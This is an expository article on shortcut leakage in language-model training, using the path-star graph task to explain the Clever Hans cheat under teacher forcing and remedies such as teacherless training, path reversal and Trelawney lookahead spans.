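# Shortcut leakage in goal-conditioned sequence training: when a provided hint reveals the answer to the model

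## Background: goals, hints and answers in a training sequence

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words, parts of words, digits or other symbols. Developers train the model on existing sequences, and many training methods add a hint, which is information about where a sequence is heading, such as a goal, a later step or the final answer to a problem. A good hint helps the model learn which steps lead to which ends. But if a hint contains too much of the answer, the model can fit the training data by copying or by a trivial lookup, and it may never learn the reasoning it will need when the hint is gone.

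### Next-token prediction and teacher forcing

Take a prompt $x$, which is the statement of a problem, and a correct answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Next-token prediction breaks the learning of this answer into $T$ separate predictions. At each position the model receives the prompt and all the earlier answer tokens, and training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the true next token becomes more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

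$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position, a model adds nothing to the sum if it gives the right token a probability of 1, and adds log 2, or about 0.69, if it splits its probability evenly between the right token and a wrong one. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this objective as the long-standing standard for language models.

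The earlier tokens in the formula, $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$, are the correct ones from the training data, even where the model would have produced something different. This practice is called teacher forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes its practical advantages: an early mistake does not spoil later predictions, updates to the model are more stable, and the hardware can process all positions at once because it does not have to wait for the model's own output. When the model is used after training, it generates one token at a time, and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

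Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics of language models have often conflated these two phases. The familiar criticism is that small errors accumulate during use. If a model errs on 1 per cent of tokens, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is above 86 per cent. This criticism assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks teacher forcing fails to produce one at all, because the correct earlier tokens make the later ones too easy to predict. They accept that a next-token predictor can in principle represent any distribution over sequences, which follows from the chain rule of probability, but training will not necessarily find the right predictor.

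### Training toward a goal

In goal-conditioned training, the model receives some information about the future along with the prompt or its current situation, and it learns what leads to that future. If $h$ is this extra information, the loss is the same as before except that each prediction now depends on $x$, $h$ and the earlier tokens.

The method has a clear form in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting in an environment. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* that an agent that aimed for one place and ended up in another has still validly demonstrated how to reach the second. Their algorithm therefore relabels the record. It takes a state, the action the agent took there, and a state reached some number of steps later, and trains the agent to produce that action when the later state is the goal. Any earlier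 moment can be paired with any later one, so a record of 50 steps yields 1,225 training examples without human labelling. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes the method the same way, with the goal typically a future state, but objects that it makes no use of the fact that the agent missed its original target.

Sequence models can also work this way, conditioning each step on a fixed goal and the current state. Some related methods, such as the Decision Transformer, use a desired total reward instead of a goal. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, show that such a model can choose badly even when nothing is wrong with the hint. In their example, a runner picks between a forest trail, which leads to success three times in four whatever the runner does next, and a ridge trail, which forks into a sure success and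 a fatal drop. A model trained on random choices at the fork gives the ridge a one-half chance of success and prefers the forest. But at the fork, the same model conditioned on success would always take the branch that leads to success, so the ridge is the better trail. More accurate prediction does not fix this, because the model already predicts correctly what follows from random choices, and the runner will not choose randomly. This fault comes from goal-conditioning itself and is distinct from the case in which a hint gives the answer away.

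### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small path-finding problem in which we can follow that case token by token. The problem uses a path-star graph, in which several separate arms meet at one start node. The model receives a list of the graph's edges, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and must write out that arm from start to goal.

Suppose the start is 7, and the two arms are 7-3-9-4-6 and 7-1-8-2-5. The goal is 5. The prompt gives the edges in shuffled order, each pointing away from the start:

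8→2, 7→3, 4→6, 1→8, 9→4, 2→5, 7→1, 3→9; start 7; goal 5

The correct output is 7, 1, 8, 2, 5.

The numbers are only names. In the original version, the data generator draws new ones from a pool of 100 and reshuffles the edges for every graph. This gives more than 10<sup>17</sup> possible combinations of graph and goal, even for a shape this small. A model is extremely unlikely to see the same graph twice, so it has to learn a method.

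Two edges lead out of node 7, to 3 and to 1, and neither edge alone shows which arm ends at the goal, 5. One way to decide is to follow both arms to their ends. A simpler way is to work backward from the goal. The only edge into 5 comes from 2, the only edge into 2 comes from 8, and the only edge into 8 comes from 1. A fourth lookup confirms that the edge into 1 comes from the start, 7, so the first step is to 1.

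After that, every step is forced. The only edge out of 1 goes to 8, the only edge out of 8 goes to 2, and from 2 the path goes to 5. The first node after the start is called the leading node, written $v_1$, and it is the only choice in the task. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, describe the difficulty in terms of direction, since the way out from the start passes through a junction and the way back from the goal does not. A model that writes from left to right has to complete the whole backward walk internally before it writes the leading node. If it can follow edges but has not learned to walk back, it will write a valid arm, but with $d$ arms to choose from, that arm will be the right one $1/d$ of the time.

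Researchers write $G(d,l)$ for a path-star graph with $d$ arms and paths of $l$ nodes, counting the start. Such a graph has $1 + d(l-1)$ nodes and $d(l-1)$ edges. The example is a $G(2,5)$, so it has nine nodes and eight edges. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, uses $D$ and $M$ instead of $d$ and $l$.

This puzzle is interesting because it is a minimal case of lookahead, not because anyone needs a language model to solve it. In lookahead, a later token has to be settled before an earlier one. Bachmann and Nagarajan compare this to writing a novel whose opening conflict makes sense only given a backstory that the reader learns much later, so the writer has to decide on the backstory first. They conjecture that the problem extends to stories, but did not test this.

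### When a hint leaks

Let $x$ be the prompt, $h$ the hint and $y$ the target, meaning the token or tokens the model is learning to predict. The training designer intends the model to use a procedure that finds $y$ from $x$ alone. For the leading node, this procedure is the backward walk. The hint leaks when $x$ and $h$ together allow the model to find $y$ with less computation than the intended procedure requires.

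A hint can save the model work without adding information about the answer, and training finds a procedure more readily when it takes less work. In the path-star task, the prompt already determines the entire answer, so a hint adds no information in the strict sense and only saves steps. In a story or a computer program, the beginning leaves many continuations open, so a later passage does narrow them down.

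The simplest case is a hint that contains the target. If the trainer inserts nodes 1 and 8 before the answer and the model must then predict the leading node, 1, it can copy that node from the hint.

A hint can also contain a token that is one lookup from the target. If the hint is only 8, the model can search the edge list for the edge that ends in 8 and read off its other node, 1. This takes one lookup instead of three. The lookup also works forward, so given 1, the model can find 8 in a single scan.

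This forward lookup needs no deliberate hint, because teacher forcing already supplies one by putting the earlier correct tokens in the model's input. The input includes 1 when the model is learning to predict 8, and 8 when it is learning to predict 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this behaviour the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to solve sums by tapping out the answer with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small involuntary movements of the people around it, and failed when it could not see anyone who knew the answer.

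Finally, the hint may contain the whole solution. With 7, 1, 8, 2, 5 in front of the answer, the model can copy every target, so the backward walk would not lower the loss at any position. The equivalent in mathematics is giving the model a full worked solution before it learns to write one. Copying may be harder to spot there, since the model can rephrase the solution without working out any of it.

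Which tokens a hint contains matters more than how many. In the example, adding the goal node 5 as a hint changes nothing because the prompt already contains it. Adding the leading node removes the difficulty, although the model still has to write three more nodes. Trainin and colleagues use this effect deliberately in a "Hinted" version of the task, which puts the first two nodes of the path in the prompt so that the model only has to learn to follow edges.

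Leakage also differs from the shortcuts that machine-learning researchers more often complain about. A model learning multiplication, for example, may come to rely on a link between the first digits of the factors and the first digits of the product. This link between prompt and answer exists however the model is trained and is still present when the model is used. Relying on it typically fails on problems unlike those in training, such as longer numbers. The Clever Hans cheat, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, depends on tokens of the answer itself, so it can fail even on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. More data does not help, because the lookup fits a million examples as well as a hundred. Frydenlund concludes more broadly that choosing what goes into a model's input is as much a form of supervision as choosing what the model must predict.

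### Informative hints that do no harm

A hint can properly reveal a lot about the target, and fill-in-the-middle training depends on hints that do. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, cut documents at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, and moved the middle after the end. The model therefore receives the text on both sides of the gap before it predicts the missing part. In a program, the later lines may use a variable that the missing lines have to define, so the later text can determine much of what the middle must contain. The technique is meant to use this information, which is also available after training. When a programmer asks for a completion halfway down a file, the model receives the rest of the file.

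Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on code and on natural language. Models trained with half of the documents rearranged predicted ordinary left-to-right text about as well as models trained only on ordinary documents. The loss covered the beginning and end of each document as well as the middle, so the models kept learning to predict tokens without seeing later text. Preliminary experiments suggested that this was crucial. Code models still use this method. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) mixes rearranged and ordinary examples in the same way but changes how it cuts the documents.

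An informative hint is a problem if it is unavailable when the model is used. A model that has learned to copy the answer from $h$ cannot do so without $h$, and its low training loss does not reflect this failure because the loss was always measured with $h$ present.

It also becomes a fault when it makes the loss so easy to reduce that training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything harder. Suppose a model has learned to follow edges on the example graph but guesses evenly between the two arms. Under teacher forcing, it predicts 7, 8, 2 and 5 perfectly and has a loss of log 2 on the leading node, which averages about 0.14 per answer token. For $G(d,l)$ in general, the average loss is $(\log d)/l$. This shrinks as the paths get longer, even though the backward walk that the model has failed to learn gets longer too, so the average loss can be close to zero for the worst planning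 failures.

A model can have too little reason to learn during training even when the hint is still available at test time. In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) tried fill-in-the-middle on path-star graphs, as well as a simpler scheme that replaced the goal with a node partway along the arm. Both did poorly, even though every test prompt still named the goal. Hu and colleagues suspect that easy shortcuts had left the model with too little reason to form a useful internal picture of the path. If the hint is only missing at test time, it can be supplied then. Thankaraj and colleagues, who copy later tokens to an earlier place as a goal, report that their models solve path-star graphs when a user supplies that goal. But if shortcuts have removed the reason to learn, the fix has to come during training, by changing what the model sees or what it must predict.

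## How a revealed answer prefix takes away the training signal

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the failure on path-star graphs as follows. The model first learns to predict most of the path with the Clever Hans cheat. The tokens it has fitted then no longer help it learn anything else, so it has to learn to predict the leading node from the training signal on that node's token alone. Later work has shown that models can learn the task under other training conditions, so these 2024 experiments are better evidence of how training can lose a useful signal than of a fixed limit on next-token prediction.

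### One lookup per token

The earlier graph has arms 7-3-9-4-6 and 7-1-8-2-5, with start node 7 and goal 5. Under teacher forcing, each prediction has one more correct node in its input than the prediction before it.

| Answer nodes in the input | Target | Cheapest way to find the target |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | copy the start node from the prompt |
| 7 | 1 | make three lookups backward from the goal |
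| 7, 1 | 8 | find the edge that begins with 1 |
| 7, 1, 8 | 2 | find the edge that begins with 8 |
| 7, 1, 8, 2 | 5 | find the edge that begins with 2, or copy the goal |

The model can predict every node after the leading one with the same rule, the forward edge lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that something like an induction head could apply this rule. An induction head is a simple circuit, common in language models, that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The prompt lists the edge from 1 to 8 with 8 directly after 1, so copying that token gives the right answer.

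The rule never uses the goal. If the prompt named 6 as the goal and the input still contained 7 and 1, the lookup would give 8 just the same. The rule is correct, and a model needs it to write out any path. But together with copying the start node, it lets the model predict four of the five tokens without working out which arm leads to the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan expected models to learn such an easy rule early, and Trainin and colleagues later found results consistent with this. Their left-to-right models, when also trained to predict the graph description, improved in two jumps separated by a long plateau. The first jump came at the same point in training at which a diffusion model solved the whole task. A diffusion model can fill in the path backward from the goal, so it needs only single lookups. Trainin and colleagues infer that both kinds of model had learned the lookups by then,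 and that the left-to-right model needed the plateau to learn the longer walk.

### What remains for the leading node

Training adjusts a model by following the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to small changes. At the model's output, the gradient has a simple form. Let $z_k$ be the score that the model gives to candidate token $k$ before it turns the scores into probabilities, and let $y$ be the right token. Then

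$$\frac{\partial\left(-\log p_\theta(y)\right)}{\partial z_k} = p_\theta(k) - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the right token and 0 for every other. A model that has learned the lookup might give node 8 a probability of 0.999, so the gradient on that score has a size of only 0.001. At the leading node, the model still splits its probability between 1 and 3, and the gradient on each score has a size of 0.5. Nearly all the remaining pressure to change comes from this one token.

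The gradient is strong but has no consistent direction. In this graph it raises the score of 1 and lowers the score of 3, but in the next graph the correct neighbour has a different number and a different place in the edge list. Over many graphs these changes largely cancel out, unless the model already computes something that separates the goal's arm from the others.

The rest of the path could have helped the model do so. Suppose the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone. Node 2 is one backward lookup from the goal, node 8 is two and node 1 is three, so a model that had learned to find 2 could build on that to find 8, and then 1. When the input reveals the earlier nodes, the model never needs these lookups. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) later restate the argument in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, where they say that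 this deprives the key decision of gradients from the rest of the path.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it is very hard for the model to learn the backward walk from the leading node alone, because the loss on that token is all-or-nothing. They treat the walk as a chain of subroutines, each of which the learner has to choose from a set of candidates. One candidate might find a node in the edge list and output the token just before it, while others output the token three or four places before it. The walk reaches node 1 only if every choice is right. If the first lookup returns 4 instead of 2, two correct lookups then lead to 9 and to 3, which is on the wrong arm. If the first two lookups are right and the third is wrong, the model reaches 8 and then outputs an unrelated token. Neither attempt beats a guess between the two neighbours, so getting only some of the links right does not lower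 the loss.

Their proposition puts this in general terms. Let $C$ be a set of candidate subroutines with discrete outputs, and let a task require a chain of $l$ of them. Assume also that the first $k$ answer tokens are sensitive, meaning that a change to any one subroutine completely changes each of those tokens. Then learning the task from those $k$ tokens alone takes time of at least the order of

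$$|C|^l$$

With ten candidates per lookup, the three lookups in the example allow 1,000 chains, and the 18 lookups in a 20-node path allow 10<sup>18</sup>. If the learner could check each lookup separately, it would have to try at most 30 candidates for the short path and 180 for the long one.

### When the search argument fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan do not give a formal proof, and they list several conditions under which a model could avoid the search. The path may be so short that the leading node is the node before the goal. The model may have seen similar problems with every step written out during its earlier training. It may also be inclined to repeat one subroutine, and so have to consider only $|C|$ possibilities instead of $|C|^l$. This last condition matters a great deal for the path-star task, because the backward walk repeats the same lookup. The exponential figure therefore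 describes a learner that treats every step as a separate choice, which a neural network need not do.

A model could also find the leading node by memorisation, ignoring the node names and storing the leading node's position in the list for every possible order of the edges. Eight edges have 40,320 orders, so the 200,000 training examples that Bachmann and Nagarajan used would contain each order about five times on average. Their models still failed on graphs of this size, so they did not learn this method either.

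In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested the all-or-nothing signal directly. They trained models to predict only the leading node, and kept the distance to the goal fixed within each run so that easier graphs could not help with harder ones. A small transformer trained from scratch succeeded when the goal was three edges from the start and failed at four. The shortest paths in the 2024 experiments had four edges, so the two results agree where they overlap, but the success at three edges shows that training on this signal does not always fail. Two much larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, reached five edges after fine-tuning. No model fine-tuned on six-edge graphs did better than chance.

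But the best models trained on five-edge graphs scored above chance on graphs of up to eight edges. They could carry out longer walks than they could discover through direct training. This supports the claim that the difficulty lies in finding the chain, though a sudden limit does not show that this difficulty grows exponentially.

In one clear case, models did not have to build the chain at all. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had models memorise the edges of one fixed path-star graph with up to 50,000 nodes. They then trained the models to predict only the leading node, which the models did on unseen paths with up to 100 per cent accuracy. The models had stored nodes from the same arm close together, so they could pick the neighbour that best matched the goal in one comparison. The original failure recurred when each prompt contained a new graph.

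### What the models learned instead

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer they trained from scratch. GPT-2 large is a 36-layer model OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text. They included Mamba, which uses a running internal state instead of a transformer's attention mechanism, to check whether the transformer architecture caused the failure. They trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes over the data, in case these would generalise long after fitting the training examples.

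All three models wrote the correct path about as often as they would by guessing the arm, which succeeds $1/d$ of the time with $d$ arms. They were correct 48.5 to 49.8 per cent of the time with two arms, 19.1 to 20.2 per cent with five, and 8.1 to 10.3 per cent with ten.

The models still fitted their training examples on these graphs perfectly, including the leading nodes. A model that guesses on new graphs can only do this by memorising the training graphs. Xu and colleagues' small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, then either discovered the full strategy or memorised the training graphs.

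To test whether the models used the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan put a randomly chosen neighbour of the start node into the answer and let the model continue. In the example, they could write 7, 3 and check whether the model adds 9, 4, 6, even though the goal is 5. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the inserted node to the end of its arm at least 95.9 per cent of the time, and usually more than 99 per cent. They output the arm's last node even though they could have copied the goal from the prompt at that position.

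Other researchers have reproduced the failure. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) used two million examples and reshuffled the edges before every pass. He trained 11 models for each number of arms from two to five, and none learned the original task. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports the same pattern on graphs with five arms of five nodes, where the training loss converged but test accuracy stayed at $1/d$.

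### Hiding the prefix

If the revealed nodes cause the failure, removing them from the input should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced every answer token in the input with the same meaningless dummy token, written \$, and kept the real path as the target. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, \underbrace{\$, \dots, \$}_{t-1})$$

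This method, called teacherless training, comes from work on faster text generation. To predict 8, the model now receives the prompt and two dummy tokens, so it cannot look up the 1. It also receives dummy tokens when tested, so training and testing conditions match.

GPT-2 large went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy on four of the six graph shapes. It scored 99.9 per cent with two arms of five nodes, 98.8 per cent with two arms of ten, 99.0 per cent with five arms of five, and 97.8 per cent with ten arms of five. In the run on five-arm graphs, its predictions became accurate first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that it had learned to work backward. The model must have worked out the rest of the path internally before it could output the first node.

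With the prefix hidden, GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph and Mamba solved none, so the method worked in 5 of the 18 combinations of model and graph. The failures scored 0.0 per cent, far worse than guessing an arm. Without the earlier nodes, a model cannot follow an arm until it has learned some of the backward walk, and in most of the failed cases the models could not fit the training data. Hiding the prefix can restore the lost signal, but it also makes every token harder to predict, so a model may learn nothing.

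### Reversing the path

The other intervention leaves the prefix visible and changes the order of the answer. The target becomes 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, so the model writes the backward walk one lookup at a time, with only one option at each step.

With this change, GPT-2 large scored at least 99.6 per cent on every graph shape tested, including those with 20 arms. GPT-Mini scored at least 99.7 per cent and Mamba at least 96.2 per cent on graphs with up to ten arms, but both scored zero on graphs with 20 arms.

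The figures below are percentages for GPT-2 large. "Follows inserted node" is how often the model continued along the arm of a randomly inserted first node.

| Graph | Ordinary training | Follows inserted node | Prefix hidden | Path reversed | Leading node only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G(2,5)$ | 48.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
| $G(2,20)$ | 49.2 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 50.4 |
| $G(5,5)$ | 19.4 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 18.9 |
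| $G(10,5)$ | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 10.4 |
| $G(20,5)$ | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 4.5 |

The results for the 20-arm graphs call for some caution. Bachmann and Nagarajan report that all three models struggled to fit the training data for these graphs under ordinary training. The two figures for GPT-2 large are also hard to reconcile, because a model that never followed an arm to its end should not get 3.5 per cent of complete paths right.

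Reversal is informative because it keeps the lookup. Teacher forcing still reveals each correct node before the model predicts the next one, and the model still finds each node with a single scan. But the lookup now solves the whole problem, including finding node 1. Without teacher forcing, the model can also produce each node it needs for the next lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan compare the reversed path to a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In the forward order, the training sequence contains the same steps, but they come after the token that depends on them.

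The cheat does harm because the model loses the help that the other tokens could have given. The last column of the table rules out direct interference with the leading node, such as the easy tokens drawing the model into a poor solution that it could not leave. Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 large on the leading node only, and it still guessed. Frydenlund found the same with his smaller models, and concluded that the cheat does not overwhelm the model or block learning directly.

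Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried three-digit addition. GPT-Mini needed fewer examples than in ordinary training when they hid the earlier digits of the sum, and fewer still when they reversed the digits. They suspect that ordinary training allows a weaker version of the cheat, because the first digits of a sum carry some information about the later ones. For example, if two single digits add up to 10 or more, the last digit of the sum is more likely to be small. They had no precise account of this cheat and did not establish how far the problem extends to ordinary text.

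### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More data corrects a bad rule when some of the new examples contradict it, but no path-star graph contradicts the edge lookup. New graphs make it harder to memorise the leading node, but training on them still does not reward a partly correct backward walk, so a model that can no longer memorise may keep guessing. Huang and colleagues trained on graphs with two arms of five nodes and found that accuracy stayed at 50 per cent whether they added examples or enlarged the model. Trainin and colleagues used up to 50 million different examples, 250 times the number in the 2024 experiments, but their left-to-right models still failed to converge when the loss covered only the path.

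Huang and colleagues built a binary-tree version of the task in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary next-token training began to work on these trees, and it improved with more data and larger models. In most settings it still did worse than training on several future tokens at once, so the lookup was probably not the only obstacle.

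### How this differs from compounding errors

On path-star graphs, accuracy hardly depends on the length of the answer, whereas compounding errors would lower it as the answer got longer. GPT-Mini scored 49.8 per cent with arms of five nodes and 49.1 per cent with arms of 20, because it made its one serious error at the leading node. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct leading node, the rest of the path was almost always right, even on paths of about 40 nodes.

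Exposure bias can make compounding errors worse. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) defines it as the mismatch between training on correct earlier tokens and generating from the model's own. A model trained only to continue correct text may be unable to recover from a mistake. Thankaraj and colleagues describe exposure bias as a further consequence of the model's failure to learn the leading node. In the path-star task, though, the model has no trouble continuing after its mistake and follows the wrong arm.

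One remedy for exposure bias is scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the correct earlier tokens with the model's own predictions during training. Fahes and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of a small Gemma model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44.7 to 46.4 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that such methods do not address a failure to learn the leading node in the first place.

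They also argue that a program that checks a model's output and makes it backtrack can repair compounding errors but not this failure. That claim is too strong for the path-star task. A program could check whether the path ends at the goal and, if it does not, make the model start again down an untried arm, which would take at most $d$ attempts. This works because there are few arms and the check is trivial. By contrast, a novelist has far too many possible openings to try, and no simple test can identify the right one.

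## Future tokens inserted as goals, and the rule that leaves two of them out

Bachmann and Nagarajan's two remedies each have a drawback. Hiding the earlier answer nodes makes every token harder to predict, and reversing the path helps only if someone knows in advance that the problem is easier backward. In April 2025, Thankaraj and colleagues proposed another approach, Trelawney. It keeps the answer visible and in its usual order, but copies a later piece of it and inserts the copy before the point where the model has to choose. Only the training data changes, so the method needs no new architecture or training software.

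The inserted future tokens serve as a hint, which can reveal the answer to the model. On path-star graphs, Thankaraj and colleagues therefore exclude the leading node and the goal from the hint.

### How Trelawney alters a sequence

The trainer first picks a decision point, a place in the answer after some token $y_d$ where the next step is hard to predict. The trainer then takes a run of later tokens, called the lookahead span and written $z$, and copies it to the decision point between two marker tokens, one that opens the span and one that closes it. The original tokens also stay where they were. The altered answer is

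$$\tilde{y} = (y_1, \dots, y_d,\ \text{open},\ z,\ \text{close},\ y_{d+1}, \dots, y_T)$$

If the decision point in the example graph comes right after the start node, and $z$ is node 8, the answer 7, 1, 8, 2, 5 becomes

7, *open*, 8, *close*, 1, 8, 2, 5

The trainer alters half of the sequences and leaves the other half as they were, so the model also practises answering without a hint.

Many hints are only ever input, but the model also has to predict $z$. Leaving aside the markers and the tokens before the decision point, the loss on an altered sequence is

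$$-\log p_\theta(z \mid x, y_{1:d}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_{d+1:T} \mid x, y_{1:d}, z)$$

The model must predict the span from the tokens before it, and can then use the span as a hint when predicting the tokens after it. When the model predicts the 8 between the markers, its input contains the prompt, the start node and the opening marker. The model has no correct node from later in the path to look up, so the Clever Hans cheat does not help. The cheat works again once the input includes the leading node.

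The trainer computes no loss on the opening marker. Otherwise the model would learn to produce it at decision points about half of the time, because half of the sequences contain it. With no loss on the marker, the person running the model decides whether to use a goal. They can leave the marker out and let the model answer as usual (the no-hint condition), insert the marker and let the model write its own span (self-generated), or write the whole span themselves (supplied). One trained model can work in all three conditions.

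### Counting the lookups on each side of the span

The rule allows two nodes of the example path into the span, 8 and 2. It excludes the leading node, 1, because the model could otherwise copy the only node that takes planning from $z$. It excludes the goal, 5, because the prompt already contains it. A path of three nodes would have no permitted span, because only the leading node and the goal come after the start.

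Thankaraj and colleagues do not count lookups, but counting them on the example graph gives a single reason for both exclusions. The model needs three backward lookups to get from the goal to the leading node. A span splits these lookups into two stages, first from the goal to $z$, which the model writes down, and then from $z$ to the leading node.

| Span $z$ | Lookups from goal 5 to $z$ | Lookups from $z$ to leading node 1 | Longer part |
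|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (excluded) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 (excluded) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The rule excludes the two nodes that do not split the walk. With $z = 1$, the model has to make all three lookups before it writes the span. With $z = 5$, it copies the goal and still has to make all three. Either permitted node splits the walk into parts of at most two lookups.

More generally, a path with $l$ nodes has nodes $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_{l-1}$ after the start, where $v_{l-1}$ is the goal. If the span starts at $v_j$, the model makes $l-1-j$ lookups to reach $v_j$ and $j-1$ more to reach the leading node. The total is always $l-2$, so the span doesn't reduce the number of lookups and only determines where the model may stop and write something down.

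Only the first node of a span affects this count. If $z$ is 8, 2, the model needs two lookups to find 8 and can then find 2 with the forward lookup. The ban on the goal is therefore slightly stricter than necessary, because only a span consisting of the goal alone leaves the walk undivided. The span 2, 5 contains the goal but divides the walk in the same place as the span 2.

The rule does not stop leakage in the sense defined earlier. With $z = 8$, the leading node is still only one lookup away. But Trelawney also trains the model to predict the hint, 8, and that prediction requires the other two lookups.

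### Why a random span gives partial credit

In ordinary training, a partly correct backward walk does not lower the loss. Choosing spans at random changes this.

Suppose the trainer picks $z$ at random from 8 and 2. A model that cannot walk backward has four candidates, because 9 and 4 occupy the same places on the other arm. Its best option is to give each a probability of one quarter, for a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. If it learns one backward lookup, from 5 to 2, it can put half of its probability on 2, rule out 4, and split the rest evenly between 8 and 9. Its loss on $z$ falls to about 1.04. A second lookup lets it rule out 9, lowering the loss to log 2, or about 0.69. The loss cannot go lower because the choice between 8 and 2 is random.

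In the altered sequences, even the leading node becomes easier to learn, because a model can find it with a single backward lookup when $z$ is 8.

The permitted spans also keep each part of the example walk within two backward lookups. This agrees with the limit Xu and colleagues found for their small transformer, which could learn two from the leading node alone but not three. The match is only suggestive, because predicting a random node on an arm is not quite the task they set. But it raises the possibility that the benefit comes from task decomposition, meaning practice on smaller versions of the problem, rather than from keeping particular nodes out of the hint.

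### With and without a hint

Thankaraj and colleagues' results on graphs with two arms of ten nodes separate the effect of training the model on spans from the effect of a written span when the model is used.

| Training | Condition during use | Share of paths correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No hint | 0.50 |
| Random spans | No hint | 0.50 |
| Random spans | Self-generated hint | 0.91 |

Without a hint, the model trained on random spans did no better than chance, and it chose well only when it wrote a later part of the path first. Finding the leading node in a ten-node path takes eight lookups, and without a hint the model has to complete them all before it writes that node. Generating a span first splits the lookups into two parts, the longer of which takes between four and seven lookups, depending on where the span starts.

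The score of 0.91 is evidence of planning, because nobody told the model which arm to take. If the model always succeeds when its span is on the correct arm, and ignores wrong spans and guesses, it must put the span on the correct arm 82 per cent of the time to score 0.91. If it follows wrong spans to the wrong end, which seems more likely, the figure is 91 per cent. Both figures are above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

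The task is a much weaker test of planning when the user supplies a hint. Every permitted node lies on the correct arm, so a user who supplies one has already made the task's only choice. If the user supplies the second node after the start, the model needs one backward lookup instead of eight. Success then shows that the model can connect a given waypoint to the start, which is useful for steering it toward a chosen end.

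It is harder to explain why training on spans would help a model that writes no span. Thankaraj and colleagues explain gains of this kind by citing *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), which distinguishes two ways a model's internal state can come to contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be needed later, even if this makes the current prediction worse. With "breadcrumbs", the information that best predicts the current token also happens to be useful later. Transformers learned to pre-cache in an artificial task that required it. On natural language, small models such as GPT-2 did little pre-caching, and larger models showed more signs of it.

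Trelawney could encourage pre-caching, because a model that has to write $z$ benefits from working out the path while it reads the prompt. That work would then also be available when no marker appears. But the unaided score of 0.50 on ten-node paths is not evidence that pre-caching happened on that task.

### The evidence for each exclusion

Thankaraj and colleagues tested one half of the rule with an ablation that put the goal back into the span and changed nothing else. If accuracy dropped, the likelier cause would be that examples of copying the goal had replaced examples that divide the walk. The drop would not indicate leakage, because the prompt names the goal either way.

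Even copying the goal may teach a model something. Huang and colleagues studied a related method, multi-token prediction, on path-star graphs with two arms of three nodes. From the start node, their small two-layer model had to predict the middle node and, through a separate output, the goal. Predicting the goal takes no lookups, but training on this extra target led the first layer to attend to the goal, which let the second layer find the node that points to it. Without the extra target, the model failed. A count of lookups misses this benefit because it leaves out the step of finding where the lookups should begin.

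The leading node is excluded on the untested argument that the model could copy the answer from $z$ and never learn to find it. This argument would be decisive if $z$ were only an input, but the model also has to predict $z$. If the trainer picked $z$ at random from 1, 8 and 2, the model would get credit for its first lookup when it predicts 2, its second when it predicts 8, and its third when it predicts 1. Allowing the leading node would therefore add the missing last step to the partial rewards, and might help. But it would also produce examples in which the model can simply copy the leading node after the span, and a model that writes its own hints would sometimes try to do all three lookups at once. Only an experiment that puts the leading node back could show which effect is larger.

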